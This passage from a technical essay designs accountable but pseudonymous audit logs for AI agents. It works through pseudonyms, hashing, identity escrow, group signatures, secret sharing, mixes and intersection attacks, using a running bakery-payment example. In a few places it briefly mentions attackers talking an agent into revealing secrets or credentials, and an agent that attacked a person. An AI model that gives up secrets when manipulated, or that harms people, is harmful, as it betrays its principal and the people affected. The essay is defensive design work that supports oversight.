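The best lifetime depends on what an auditor hopes to notice. Suppose one in every 100 records from a certain principal is a misdirected payment, and the auditor will spot the problem if two of them carry the same pseudonym. At the running example's rate of 876 records a year, the figures are:

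| Lifetime of a pseudonym | Average number of records under it | Chance in a year that two misdirected payments share one |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.4 | 9% |
| One week | 17 | 48% |
| One month | 73 | 89% |
| One year | 876 | Over 99% |

Monthly pseudonyms look like a good compromise. The auditor would usually notice the repetition, and a court that opened one pseudonym would expose about 73 records instead of 876. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a faulty update made the agent misdirect six payments in one afternoon, a daily pseudonym would be enough to reveal the pattern. A fraudster who cheated one seller every other month would escape notice under monthly pseudonyms.

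A new pseudonym does little good if the records' contents still match, as Xu and colleagues found with one of their workflows.

### Where the comparison with mail breaks down

Chaum's mixes never need to read the letters they forward, but someone must be able to read an agent's log records to audit them. This difference matters because a description of an action often identifies the person behind it.

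When an agent books a dental appointment for a household, the dentist will not accept a pseudonym, so the agent supplies a child's name and date of birth. When it books a boiler service, the engineer needs the address. If the log contains these calls in full, the household can be identified from it.

Deleting the names and addresses gives limited protection, because the remaining details can identify someone in combination. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 principals have children, 25% have a dog and 5% live in a particular district. If the three traits are independent, appointments with a children's dentist, a vet and a boiler engineer who covers only that district would together narrow the candidates to about four (1,000 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.05). Any one of those appointments alone would leave at least 50. A fourth appointment might be enough to single out one household.

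Duan and colleagues used language models as attackers, and the models inferred personal traits much better than exact identifiers, but they had no list of candidates to choose from. Xu and colleagues had the attacker choose among 32 known customers, and a common form of redaction usually failed to hide the right one. Neither study used logs from real people's agents, but an attacker reading such a log would probably be closer to the position in Xu's study if the list of participating principals were public, as it might be if they were all customers of one bank.

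### Hashing, coarsening and encrypting the details

Sharif's remedy is to log a hash of the details. He writes that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the content, but an attacker can guess short or predictable content and check each guess against the hash. Zimmer and colleagues cite research showing that people can uncover hashed e-mail addresses and similar identifiers by trying all the likely values. In Sharif's benchmarks, an ordinary computer takes about 0.01 milliseconds to compute a hash. At that speed, it could try every whole-dollar amount up to $1 million in about ten seconds. If the hash covered the amount and the recipient's account together, an attacker with a list of 1,000 possible accounts would need less than three hours. One sample input hash in the draft unintentionally shows this weakness, since its visible part matches the start of the hash of the word "test".

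Adding a long random string before hashing, as Chaum did before encrypting, defeats this attack. Anyone checking the record then needs the string. If only the buyer has it, the buyer can block the investigation by losing it.

Even with the string, a hash can only confirm content that someone already has. The seller in the running example knows the right account number but not the wrong one, so they cannot use the hash to find out where the money went. Sharif also stores the agent's reasoning as a hash, so an investigator who wants to know why the agent chose that account must get the original text from whoever runs the separate system, who may well be the buyer.

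When someone uses their right under European law to have personal data deleted, Sharif replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and place in the chain. The law makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but if the buyer asked for deletion before the seller complained, the keeper of the log would not know that there was a claim.

Another remedy is to make the details less exact. The log could give the hour instead of the millisecond, "$10,000 to $25,000" instead of $18,000, and "kitchen equipment" instead of the model of an oven. If only one of the 100 records in a batch is for exactly $18,000, a clerk at the buyer's bank could pick it out. If five records fall within the range, the clerk has five candidates, but so does the investigator, who may have to ask the court to open all five unless the seller can identify the right one. The buyer's agent could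 avoid this by giving the seller the record's identifier at the time of purchase.

The remaining option is to keep the details exact but encrypt them separately from the rest of the record. An auditor could then read the outline and search for patterns, while the details stayed encrypted until a court asked for them. This preserves the most evidence, but someone must guard the decryption keys for years. A dishonest principal could also encrypt unrelated text in place of the account number, and nobody would notice until the court had it decrypted. That risk is smaller if the principal doesn't write the record. Sharif recommends that, for agents with verified identities, an independent component such as a gateway should observe the agent's traffic and write the log. The gateway would see everything the agent did, so the principals would have to trust it with the details that the encryption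 hides from everyone else.

Encryption also makes the details hard to search. Suppose the police learn that a fraudster controls a certain account and want to find every payment to it. A secure index, which Zimmer and colleagues adapt for PEEPLL, would allow this without decrypting the records. Each record comes with a row of bits, and a secret key determines which bits to set to 1 for each word in the record. To search for the account number, the key holder works out which bits that number would set, and a computer looks for records in which all of them are 1.

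Some records will match by chance, because other words happened to set the same bits. With k bits per word, the rate of false matches is about 1 in 2ᵏ. The 1,000 principals in the running example produce 876,000 records a year, so a search of one year's records would return about 855 false matches with k = 10 and about one with k = 20. A precise index helps the police, but it also lets the key holder find every principal who has paid an abortion clinic or a union, so the power to search the contents needs as much protection as the power to recover names.

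### The disputed record in full and reduced form

Suppose a bakery buys an oven, and a freight company delivers it without telling the seller the address. The table shows a full record of the payment and a reduced one that combines the three remedies. The escrow keepers hold two decryption keys, A for facts about the transaction and B for facts about the buyer.

| Field | Full record | Reduced record |
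|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 June 2026, 10:04:17 | 3 June 2026, between 10:00 and 11:00 |
| Principal | Marlow Street Bakery | Pseudonym for June |
| Action | Payment of $18,000 | Payment of $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Exact amount | $18,000 | Encrypted, key A |
| Account paid | Full account number | Hash with a random string; number encrypted, key A |
| Invoice and agents' messages about payment | Full text, including the seller's account number | Encrypted, key A |
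| Approval | Given before payment | Given before payment |
| Outcome | Success | Success |
| Delivery | 12 Marlow Street | Encrypted, key B |
| Bakery's instruction to its agent | "Get the oven we saw on Friday" | Encrypted, key B |

A reader of the reduced log learns that somebody's agent made a fairly large payment one morning in June. The reader can also find about 73 other records from the same principal that month, but not the bakery's name or street.

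At the time of purchase, the bakery's agent gives the seller the record's identifier and the random string. When the money fails to arrive, the seller hashes the string together with the seller's own account number. The result does not match the hash in the record, which proves that the recorded payment went to a different account. The seller does not learn which one, although anyone with the string can test guessed account numbers against the hash. The seller can take this proof to court without knowing who the buyer is.

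The court can then ask the escrow keepers to use key A. If the messages show that the bakery's agent copied the account number wrongly, the seller has a good reason to ask for the bakery's name. If they show that the seller's own agent supplied the wrong number, the bakery may owe nothing more, and the court can dismiss the claim without learning the bakery's name.

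## Issuing pseudonyms and placing the real identity in escrow

In the reduced record, the bakery appears only as a pseudonym for June. Anyone can generate a key pair and call the public key a pseudonym, so the seller needs evidence that this one belongs to a verified principal and that a court could identify that principal. Chaum's roster provides such evidence, but many applications have to be processed together, and tracing a name requires every mix to cooperate. Cryptographers later found ways to issue one key at a time. These methods differ in what the issuer learns, whether observers can link one use of a key to the next, and whether anyone can recover the name.

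### Blind signatures

Suppose a business registry checks the bakery's papers and signs the public key that the bakery's agent will use in June. A seller who trusts the registry can verify the signature to confirm that the key belongs to a registered business. But the registry has seen the key, so it would recognise every record signed with it. A blind signature lets the registry sign the key without seeing it.

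In the RSA signature scheme, the registry publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All arithmetic is modulo n, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by n. The registry chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original value. A real n has hundreds of digits, but this example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with m = 5 standing for the agent's public key.

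1. The agent picks a random blinding factor, r = 2, and computes m × rᵉ = 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. It sends the 7 to the registry with proof of the bakery's identity.
2. The registry checks the identity, computes 7ᵈ = 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33, and returns the 28.
3. The agent divides by the blinding factor: 28 ÷ 2 = 14.

The 14 is the registry's signature on 5. Anyone can check it by computing 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The method works because (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r, so dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m.

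The registry saw only 7 and 28. If it later comes across a record signed with key 5, it cannot tell whether this was the bakery's key. A blinding factor of 2 turns 5 into 7, but a factor of 26 turns a key of 2 into 7, and every other usable key also has a factor that turns it into 7. More computing power therefore doesn't help. Chaum called this property unconditional untraceability in *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992). In the same article, he described an authority that signs blinded public keys for people to use as pseudonyms.

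In practice the agent blinds a hash of the key, because someone with plain RSA signatures on 5 and 2 could multiply them to forge a signature on 10. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a modern version that avoids this. Persona, a company that verifies identities, uses this version to sign tokens that the company cannot trace back to the request.

The registry still knows when it signed a key for the bakery. If it signed only one key on 1 June and a new pseudonym appeared in the log that evening, it could guess that the pseudonym was the bakery's, so agents should collect their signed keys well before using them. The registry also cannot write an expiry date into a key it doesn't see. Chaum's proposed digital bank could not write a value into its notes for the same reason, so it would use a different signing key for each denomination. A registry could similarly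 use a different signing key each month, so that all of June's pseudonyms expire together.

With blind signatures, the unpaid seller can prove that some registered business owes $18,000 but cannot find out which one. Only the bakery could show that the pseudonym was its own, for example by revealing the blinding factor.

### Untraceable ransoms and fair blind signatures

Chaum designed blind signatures for electronic cash, where the message m is the serial number of a banknote. *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes* (von Solms and Naccache, 1992) used a kidnapping in Tokyo to show the danger of blind signatures. In the early 1970s a man opened a bank account under a false name, kidnapped a television actor's baby and demanded 5 million yen, payable into the account. The police programmed the bank's central computer to trace withdrawals as they happened, placed officers near the cash machines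 and caught the kidnapper when he used his card.

With blind signatures he would not have needed the card. He could have blinded a set of serial numbers and mailed them to the authorities, with instructions to sign them and publish the results in a newspaper. He would then have bought the newspaper, divided out his blinding factors and spent the money without anyone being able to connect the notes with the ransom. A criminal could extort pseudonyms from a registry in the same way and run agents that appeared to have verified principals.

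Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch (1995), in *Fair Blind Signatures*, proposed signatures that stay blind unless a judge helps trace them. In one version, the agent prepares 40 blinded candidates, each containing the signing session's number encrypted with the judge's public key. The registry picks 20 at random and makes the agent reveal how it built them. If all 20 are correct, the registry signs the other 20 together. An agent could hide the session number from the judge only if every opened candidate were correct and every unopened one false, which even with the best strategy would happen about once in 138 billion attempts. The judge takes no part in the signing and only has to publish a key.

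If the seller complains, the judge decrypts the session number in the signature, and the registry looks up who was at that session. The designers also considered tracing in the opposite direction, from a session to the signature it produced, which would have let the Tokyo police recognise the ransom notes. In an agent log, this second kind of tracing would start with the bakery's name and find its records. The designers could remove either direction and keep the other by replacing one of the encryptions with a hash.

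A judge could get around this restriction and trace in the forbidden direction by trying every case. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it inefficient. In the running example, however, 1,000 principals would use only 12,000 monthly pseudonyms a year, so a judge with an ordinary computer could open them all and find the bakery's.

Fair blind signatures also don't stop a kidnapper who demands that the bank issue truly blind signatures instead. Stadler and colleagues left this problem open. *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*, by Jakobsson and Yung, proposed signatures that can require an ombudsman's help to verify, so that the bank's signature alone would not always make a coin valid. A registry can cancel the signing key it used under duress and issue new pseudonyms to everyone it has verified, a cruder remedy that would ruin a bank.

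### Identity escrow

Kilian and Petrank described the general arrangement in *Identity Escrow* (1998). Their example is a parking garage where drivers need to prove only that they have a valid pass. But if somebody commits a murder there one night, the police have good reason to ask who was inside.

The scheme has four parties. An issuer, such as the registry, gives the client a certificate. The client then shows a verifier, such as the garage or the oven seller, that it has a certificate. It also gives the verifier its identity in a form the verifier cannot read, and proves that an escrow keeper could read that identity. If something goes wrong, the verifier passes the unreadable identity to the escrow keeper, who recovers the name.

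The seller receives the proof before shipping the oven. Without it, the seller would discover only in court whether the bakery had put its identity in escrow. Kilian and Petrank also require that neither the verifier nor the escrow keeper can use what it learns to impersonate the client. Otherwise a corrupt escrow keeper could open the bakery's identity once and then make purchases in its name.

Kilian and Petrank contrast this with key escrow, in which an authority can decrypt people's private messages. Two people writing to each other gain nothing from key escrow and can easily avoid it, but a seller benefits from identity escrow and can refuse customers who don't use it. Their argument depends on the injured party also being the verifier. Scott Shambaugh never agreed to deal with the agent that attacked him, so in a case like his, the website that published the article would have to demand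 the proof on behalf of everyone the article might hurt.

The scheme is also meant to keep the escrow keeper out of ordinary business. If the keeper's power lies in secure hardware, the hardware can stay in a bank vault until somebody needs it. People could even appoint a keeper who has published a public key but doesn't know about the appointment. As a further safeguard, the keeper cannot identify anyone until a verifier hands over the encrypted identity. An agent log would remove this safeguard if every record contained the encrypted identity and the escrow keepers could read the log. The log could avoid this by recording only a hash of the encrypted identity and leaving the encrypted identity itself with the seller.

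In the most practical scheme that Kilian and Petrank discuss, the escrow keeper recovers a number and has to ask the issuer, a separate organisation, whose number it is. Both organisations must therefore agree before anyone loses anonymity, but the keeper can't find out the name if the issuer has closed down or refuses to help. The issuer could prevent this by regularly sending its list of names and numbers to the keeper, but the keeper could then identify people without the issuer's agreement.

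### Group signatures

The two-organisation scheme uses group signatures, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Any member of a group can sign for the group, and anyone can verify the signature with a single public key. An outsider cannot tell which member signed, or whether two signatures came from the same member, but a group manager can. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers* (2001), give the example of a purchasing department that signs all its orders this way. If a sports car arrives instead of pencils, the department's manager can find out who ordered it.

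To join, a member picks a secret and computes an identifier from it with a formula that nobody can feasibly reverse. The manager signs the identifier, and this signature is the membership certificate. The member later uses a zero-knowledge proof to prove that they know both the certificate and the secret, without revealing anything else. The manager never learns the secret and so cannot sign in the member's name.

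Camenisch and Lysyanskaya note that any group signature scheme can serve as an identity escrow scheme, and vice versa. To use a group signature for identity escrow, the seller makes up a random message and the agent signs it for the group. Kilian and Petrank would add the time and the seller's name to the message so that nobody could reuse the signature elsewhere. To turn identity escrow into a group signature, the member replaces the verifier's random questions with a hash that depends on the message. Agent logs need signatures because an auditor who reads a record a year later was not there to ask the questions.

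For the registry, the group would be all 1,000 principals. One organisation could admit members and another could open signatures, a division that *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) includes in its definition. The opener must also prove that it named the right member, and a court could check that proof. *Lacan* (2026), a design for making users of anonymity networks accountable, instead gives one trusted manager the power both to admit members and to open signatures.

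If the bakery signed every record with an ordinary group signature, opening one signature would expose only that record. But the auditor could not tell when two misdirected payments came from the same principal, whereas monthly pseudonyms usually make this possible. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) discusses linkable group signatures, which let an observer recognise signatures from the same anonymous member. Opening one of these reveals the signer of all the linked ones. The same work describes ring signatures, in which the signer picks a group from public information, without a manager, and nobody can open the result. Ring signatures suit a whistle-blower, but like blind signatures, they would leave the seller unable to uncover the real identity behind a record.

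### A credential that carries an encrypted name

A group signature proves only that the signer belongs to the group. The seller may also want to know that the buyer is a business or carries insurance. An anonymous credential is an issuer's signature on a set of such facts, called attributes. The holder can prove some of them and hide the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) explains that a good system keeps uses of the credential unlinkable even if the issuer and all the verifiers pool what they know. The attributes a holder proves can still help identify it. If 40 of the 1,000 principals are bakeries, an agent that proves it works for a bakery has an anonymity set of 40.

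Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), built the first practical system that let people use one credential any number of times without returning to the issuer and without anyone being able to link the uses. For each transaction, the user could either set the conditions under which an authority could recover their identity or choose unconditional anonymity. An agent log would have to reject records that took the unconditional option, because dishonest principals would always choose it.

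Microsoft published a detailed escrow design for U-Prove, its anonymous credential technology. Zaverucha (2013) specified the mathematics in *U-Prove ID Escrow Extension*, and Paquin (2013) explained the purpose in *Privacy and accountability in identity systems*. Both call the escrow keeper the Auditor, although it decrypts identities rather than examining logs.

A small example of the encryption uses the powers of 2 modulo 23. These repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The escrow keeper's private key is 7, and its public key is H = 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The bakery's credential, which U-Prove calls a token, contains a secret attribute, x = 4. The bakery uses x to compute an escrow pseudonym, P = 2⁴ = 16, and the registry records 16 beside the name Marlow Street Bakery in a private table.

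For each record, the agent picks a random number, r, and computes

E₁ = 2ʳ and E₂ = P × Hʳ

With r = 5 this gives the pair (9, 18), which goes into the record. For the next record the agent might pick r = 2 and get (4, 13), so an observer cannot tell from the pairs that both records hide the same escrow pseudonym. To open the first record, the keeper raises E₁ to the power of its private key, which gives 9⁷ = 4 modulo 23. It then divides 18 by 4 and gets 16, because 4 × 16 = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The registry then looks up 16 in its table.

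### Proving that the encrypted name is not junk

A dishonest bakery could replace (9, 18) with random numbers, and the seller would not notice. U-Prove therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof that the pair correctly encrypts a value derived from an attribute in the token.

The agent begins with a commitment, a value that fixes x without revealing it, and shows that the commitment matches the token the registry signed. It then picks a random mask, say 6, and runs the formulas for the commitment and the encryption on the mask instead of on x. A hash of all the results produces a challenge, say 3. The agent publishes

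mask − challenge × x = 6 − 3 × 4 = −6

which is 5 modulo 11. The 5 doesn't give x away, because every possible x would produce a 5 with some mask. The seller puts this same 5 into two equations, one for the commitment and one for the encrypted pair. Except by a lucky guess, both come out right only if the same x is behind both. With the very large numbers in a real system, a lucky guess is practically impossible. The agent cannot work backwards from a convenient challenge either, since the challenge depends on values that it has to fix beforehand. It can include other data in the hash, such as the conditions under which the keeper may decrypt, and nobody can then change those conditions later.

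Someone has to check this proof promptly, and the seller is better placed to do so than the log. If the record arrives through the mixes, the log can reject it for a faulty proof but cannot trace it to its sender. The seller, however, can refuse to ship the oven until the agent supplies a valid proof. But even a valid proof shows only that the encrypted value is the one the registry put in the token, so the name is only as reliable as the registry's checks.

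The registry must also keep each row of its table for as long as the policy allows the name to be revealed, and Zaverucha recommends deleting old rows after that. For example, if a token is valid for one month and the policy allows a name to be revealed for up to one month after use, the registry should delete the row after two months. The keeper could still decrypt the 16 after that, but nobody would know whose it was.

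Alternatively, x can be an identity number from a fairly small range, such as a social security number. No table is needed then, because whoever decrypts P can try every possible number until one fits. Paquin suggests that the police might accept spending a couple of days searching for a driver's licence number. But the small range also lets the escrow keeper find the name without the registry.

Each U-Prove token has its own public key, so showing a token twice makes the two uses linkable. A credential in Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system can be shown any number of times without linking the uses. *A Short Paper on How to Improve U-Prove Using Self-Blindable Certificates*, by Hanzlik and Kluczniak, proposes a way to hide the token's key. Without that extension, a principal who wants unlinkable records needs a separate token for each one. For monthly pseudonyms, one token a month is enough,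 because the auditor is supposed to link records within the month. Zaverucha recommends a new x for each token, because anyone who stole the escrow keeper's private key could otherwise link all the bakery's tokens.

| Method | What the issuer learns | Are two uses linkable? | Can anyone recover the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind signature | Who asked for keys and how many, but not which keys | Only under the same key | Only with the holder's help |
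| Fair blind signature | The same | Only under the same key | Yes, a judge and the issuer together |
| Group signature | Who the members are | No, except in linkable versions | Yes, the group manager or a separate opener |
| Reusable anonymous credential with escrow | Who holds a credential and with what attributes | No, unless the attributes give the holder away | Yes, if the holder has encrypted the name |
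| U-Prove token with escrow | Who holds a token, and its escrow pseudonym | Only under the same token | Yes, the escrow keeper, usually with the issuer's table |

Slamanig observes that anonymous credentials are still not widely deployed after about 25 years of research. Designers of an agent log that used them would therefore have little operating experience to draw on, even though the mathematics is well understood.

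### Dividing the power to decrypt

In the example so far, one escrow keeper holds the private key, 7, and could decrypt the escrow pseudonym in every record. Zaverucha notes that several keepers can share the key by a method that Adi Shamir invented. The method hides the secret in a straight line. To share 7 so that any two of three keepers can recover it, somebody picks a random slope, here 3, and computes points on the line

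f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

The keepers receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and f(3) = 16, which is 5. The secret is f(0), the point where the line starts. Two points determine a line, so any two keepers can find it:

- Keepers 1 and 2 see that one step along the line changes the value by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 is 7.
- Keepers 2 and 3 see a step of 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from 2 is −4, which is 7.
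- Keepers 1 and 3 see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6, over two steps, so one step is 3. One step back from 10 is again 7.

One keeper alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits that keeper's share with exactly one slope. Keeper 1's share, 10, fits a line that starts at 7 with slope 3, but it also fits one that starts at 6 with slope 4. For a threshold of three, the person sharing the secret would use a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

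Paquin suggests splitting the key between a law enforcement agency and a civil liberties group, which would combine their parts when a court ordered it. But whoever handled the assembled key could copy it and decrypt every other record. The keepers can avoid this by applying their shares to the record separately. Keeper 1 raises E₁ to its own share, 9¹⁰ = 18, and keeper 2 does the same, 9² = 12. Twice the first share minus the second is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, so squaring the first result and dividing by the second gives 18² ÷ 12 = 4. This is the same value that a single keeper with the whole key obtained from 9⁷, and it opens this one record without either keeper seeing the whole key, 7.

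Whoever picked the line also knows the secret. To avoid this, each keeper can pick its own random line and send every other keeper that keeper's point on it. Each keeper then adds the points it received to its own point on the line it picked. The sums lie on a new line, and no keeper knows where that line starts, so none knows the secret.

The keepers can share keys A and B, which protect the details of the payment and the buyer, in the same way. Each key uses a separate secret, so a court can unlock one without the others. In the running example, two keepers are enough to recover a name, so the registry would have to give each keeper a copy of its table.

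The power to issue credentials is also worth dividing, because a corrupt registry employee could otherwise create credentials for businesses that don't exist. The escrow keepers would then have no real name to reveal. Slamanig describes systems in which several issuers share one signing key and a minimum number of them must cooperate to issue a credential.

### One key per principal, per agent or per task

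Everything described so far would work equally well for a person with a smart card, but an AI agent, unlike a person, can be copied. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that anyone with an AI model's files can run many copies of it at once, and that nothing guarantees a copy is unique unless it is tied to particular hardware. They cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are password-like strings that give a program access to a service. Only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

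The simplest choice is one key for each principal. Suppose the bakery has three agents, for purchasing, bookkeeping and customer messages, that all sign with its key. Sharing the key doesn't harm the seller, because every record can still be traced to the bakery. But the bakery may not be able to tell which agent misdirected the $18,000, and if it cancels the key, all three stop working. A thief who copies the key can also run up debts that will be attributed to the bakery through escrow.

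If each of the bakery's three agents had its own key and all were equally active, opening a record would expose about a third of the records under the bakery's keys instead of all of them. The bakery could also cancel the purchasing agent's key without stopping the other two. In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, every agent needs its own registered key, and the principal must deliberately link each one. He and colleagues regard this step as the moment when the principal knowingly accepts responsibility. Outsiders cannot use the system to tell which agents share a principal, but the agency that records the links can, because they all lead to the same reference number.

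Other designs lack this protection. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the principal signs a certificate for each agent, and the certificate contains the principal's public key. Anyone who sees the certificates of the bakery's three agents can tell the agents have the same owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) ties an agent's actions to a verifiable human principal so others can follow the chain of responsibility.

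It is also uncertain what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether someone who copies an agent has copied only the model, or also its instructions and the whole conversation so far, and which of two copies is then the original. If the key is in a file that is copied with the agent, both copies sign as the same agent and the log cannot distinguish them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps keys in hardware, with a different key for each service, because an attacker can talk an agent into giving up a secret it can read. A copy on another machine would then have no key. Two copies on the same machine might still be able to use the same hardware, which would then need to distinguish them.

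A key for each task limits the damage further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving agents identities that are valid for minutes and renew automatically. A thief who copied such a key would have little time to use it, and opening a record would expose only that task. The keys would also distinguish two copies of an agent, as long as the copies never worked on the same task. But the auditor could no longer see when an agent repeated an error across tasks, and the registry might have to issue a token for every record.

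A principal with hundreds of keys could also cheat one seller and approach the next under a new key. To prevent this, Paquin proposes that each user prove, without revealing their identity, that they are not on a list of banned users. After a court named the bakery's owner as a fraudster, the registry could add the owner to that list, which would disable all the remaining tokens.

A reusable credential would remove the need for so many tokens, since one secret can produce a fresh, unlinkable proof for every task. But anyone who copies that secret can do everything the bakery can, so the agent should not hold it. To stop people from lending their credentials, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed their system so that anyone who shared one would share all the others as well. This might deter a person from lending out a gym membership, but if an attacker tricked an agent into revealing one credential,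 the attacker would also get all the others, and with them the bakery's entire identity.

As a compromise, the bakery in the running example could keep the key for its June pseudonym in secure hardware and use it to sign a short-lived key for each running copy of an agent. The auditor could then link the month's records and see which copy made which payment, and a stolen short-lived key would expire within minutes. The certificates could resemble those in *AESP*, which already include a spending limit and an expiry date, but would carry the June pseudonym instead of the owner's permanent key. The *AESP* certificates also include a hash of the principal's spending policy. If the policy stayed the same in July, the identical hash would link the two months, so the bakery would have to add a new random string to the policy before hashing it.

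## Sending records through mixes and proving that none is missing

The bakery's agent now has a pseudonym for June, an encrypted identity and a reduced record of the oven payment. To get the record into the shared log without showing who sent it, the agent encrypts the record in layers and submits it to the cascade of mixes. Anyone who reads the log later also needs evidence that nobody changed or dropped a record on the way.

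### Batches, padding and dummy records

Because every item in a batch must be the same size, the designer has to choose a size that suits most records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype agent log that uses 512 bytes per record. Nym, a mix network people can use for web browsing, sends packets with room for 2,048 bytes. A typical agent record would fill a quarter of that space, and the rest would be padding. A record with a long encrypted invoice would need several items, which the agent could spread over several batches so that an observer could not identify the record by counting them.

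Delay does very little harm to a log. In *Are we collaborative yet?*, Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch (2026) had people answer quiz questions together with a simulated partner while the software delayed their messages. Participants coped with average delays of one and four seconds, had some difficulty at seven and struggled at ten. Nobody waits for a log entry as they would for a partner's reply, so the 10:00 batch can leave the last mix after 11:00 without affecting a seller who notices a missing payment a week later. Mixmaster, an early network for anonymous e-mail, had a median delay of 2.7 hours in 2006, and an agent log could use delays that long again. An auditor who wanted to stop a malfunctioning agent within minutes would need a separate alarm.

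Dummy records also add little traffic. If each of the 1,000 principals submits one 2,048-byte item every hour, real or dummy, each sends about 49 kilobytes a day, less than the size of most photographs. But if some agents need to send ten items an hour, everyone else has to send ten as well.

Without dummies, a few heavy users can reduce the anonymity of everyone else in a batch, because the anonymity set consists of principals, not records. If a retailer's agents produced 91 of the 100 records in a batch, the other nine could come from at most nine principals. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) includes a simulation of a mix with 150 users and describes the usual remedy, which is to limit how many items one user can put in a batch. With a limit of five, 100 records must come from at least 20 principals, but the retailer would need 19 hourly batches to submit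 its 91 records.

### Prochlo, a mix for software reports

Google's Prochlo is the closest existing system to a mixed agent log. It handles telemetry, the reports that software sends to its developer about how people use it. For instance, a developer may want to know which applications still use an outdated feature of an operating system, but the answers also show who has a gambling program. Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *Prochlo*, divide the work into three steps:

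1. An encoder on the user's device removes identifiers, makes details less exact and may split a report into fragments. It then encrypts the result in two layers.
2. A shuffler removes the outer layer, discards the arrival time and internet address, collects reports for perhaps a day and passes them on in random order.
3. An analyser removes the inner layer and stores the contents.

The shuffler has the senders' identities and the analyser has the contents of their reports, so together they could match the two. Google's design therefore calls for an independent shuffler, or for secure hardware that proves to each device which shuffling program it is running. Each report also carries a label, such as a hash of the application's name, and the shuffler discards reports whose label appears fewer than, say, ten times, so reports about a program that only one person uses never reach the analyser.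 The shuffler varies this threshold at random so that nobody can infer an exact count.

Prochlo can combine this with differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn about one person from the results. With the limit set at ε, seeing the results can change the odds of any guess about that person by at most a factor of e^ε, except with some very small probability. Each device can provide this protection by adding random errors to its own report. Google's earlier system for the Chrome browser, RAPPOR, did this with billions of reports a day, but the errors hid a lot of useful information. Bittau and colleagues write that analysts might miss a pattern that appeared in a million out of a billion reports.

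Shuffling lets principals add less random error to their answers for the same protection. Suppose the keeper of the agent log asks 1,000 principals whether their agents misdirected a payment in June, and each gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. If the keeper can see who gave each answer, a yes from the bakery triples the odds that its agent misdirected a payment. If a mix removes the names first, the keeper sees only the total number of yeses. The bakery's true answer changes the expected total by half a yes, while the random errors give the total a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 1/4 × 3/4), or about 14. Even if the keeper knew everyone else's true answer and the total was two standard deviations higher than expected, the odds for the bakery would rise by only about 8%. *DP-Cryptography* (2020) notes that shuffling can strengthen differential privacy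 in this way and so make the analysis more accurate.

An agent log could copy Prochlo's batches and layers of encryption, and use random errors for monthly statistics. It could not apply random errors or a threshold to individual records, because a record that gives the wrong account one time in four would be useless to a court, and a threshold would delete the $18,000 payment because no other record looks like it. Prochlo also prevents the analyser from combining one person's reports. Monthly pseudonyms are meant to let an auditor combine one principal's records, which exposes the log to another attack.

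### Following a pseudonym from batch to batch

Suppose an observer can read the log and see which principals submit items each hour, and nobody sends dummies. When the bakery's June pseudonym appears in a batch, its holder must be one of the roughly 100 principals who submitted something that hour. When it appears again three hours later, its holder must have submitted something in both hours. Cryptographers call this way of narrowing the candidates an intersection attack. Each of the other 999 principals is active in a given hour with probability 0.1, so after the pseudonym has appeared in t batches, the expected number of them who are still candidates is 999 × 0.1ᵗ.

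| Batches in which the pseudonym appears | Other principals who remain, on average | Chance that only the bakery remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% |

The bakery's agents are active in one hour out of ten, so on average they appear in four batches in less than two days. Someone who posted one letter a week would take a month to leave as many clues.

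The university, which runs the first mix, sees the list of submitters every hour and can read the log like anyone else, so it could identify the bakery without help from the other two operators. One honest mix protects a sender within a single batch, but not against someone who compares the submitters with the pseudonyms that come out over many batches.

The attack would take longer if principals kept similar hours. If half of them were active in each hour of the working day, each batch would rule out only half the remaining candidates, and it would take ten batches to narrow them to about one. But an observer may be able to use patterns of communication as well as presence and absence. Davitt and colleagues cite recent experiments, including intersection attacks on social media data, in which studying these patterns made attacks more effective.

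A fresh pseudonym for every batch would stop the attack but would also prevent the auditor from noticing repeated errors. Longer batches would help, but even daily ones would leave too few principals with the same pattern of activity to hide the bakery. About 92% of principals would submit something in a daily batch (1 − 0.9²⁴). If the bakery's pseudonym appeared on 28 of the 30 days in June, about 97 other principals would have been active on all 28 (999 × 0.92²⁸). Anyone who submitted a record on either of the other two days must have a different pseudonym. Only 8% of principals submit nothing on a given day, so the expected number of other principals who fit the pattern is 97 × 0.08², or fewer than one.

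Dummy items are the better defence. If all 1,000 principals submit an item every hour, every list is the same and comparing the lists rules out nobody. Principals would have to do this without gaps, because a record that appears while someone's computer is off cannot be theirs.

### The anonymity trilemma

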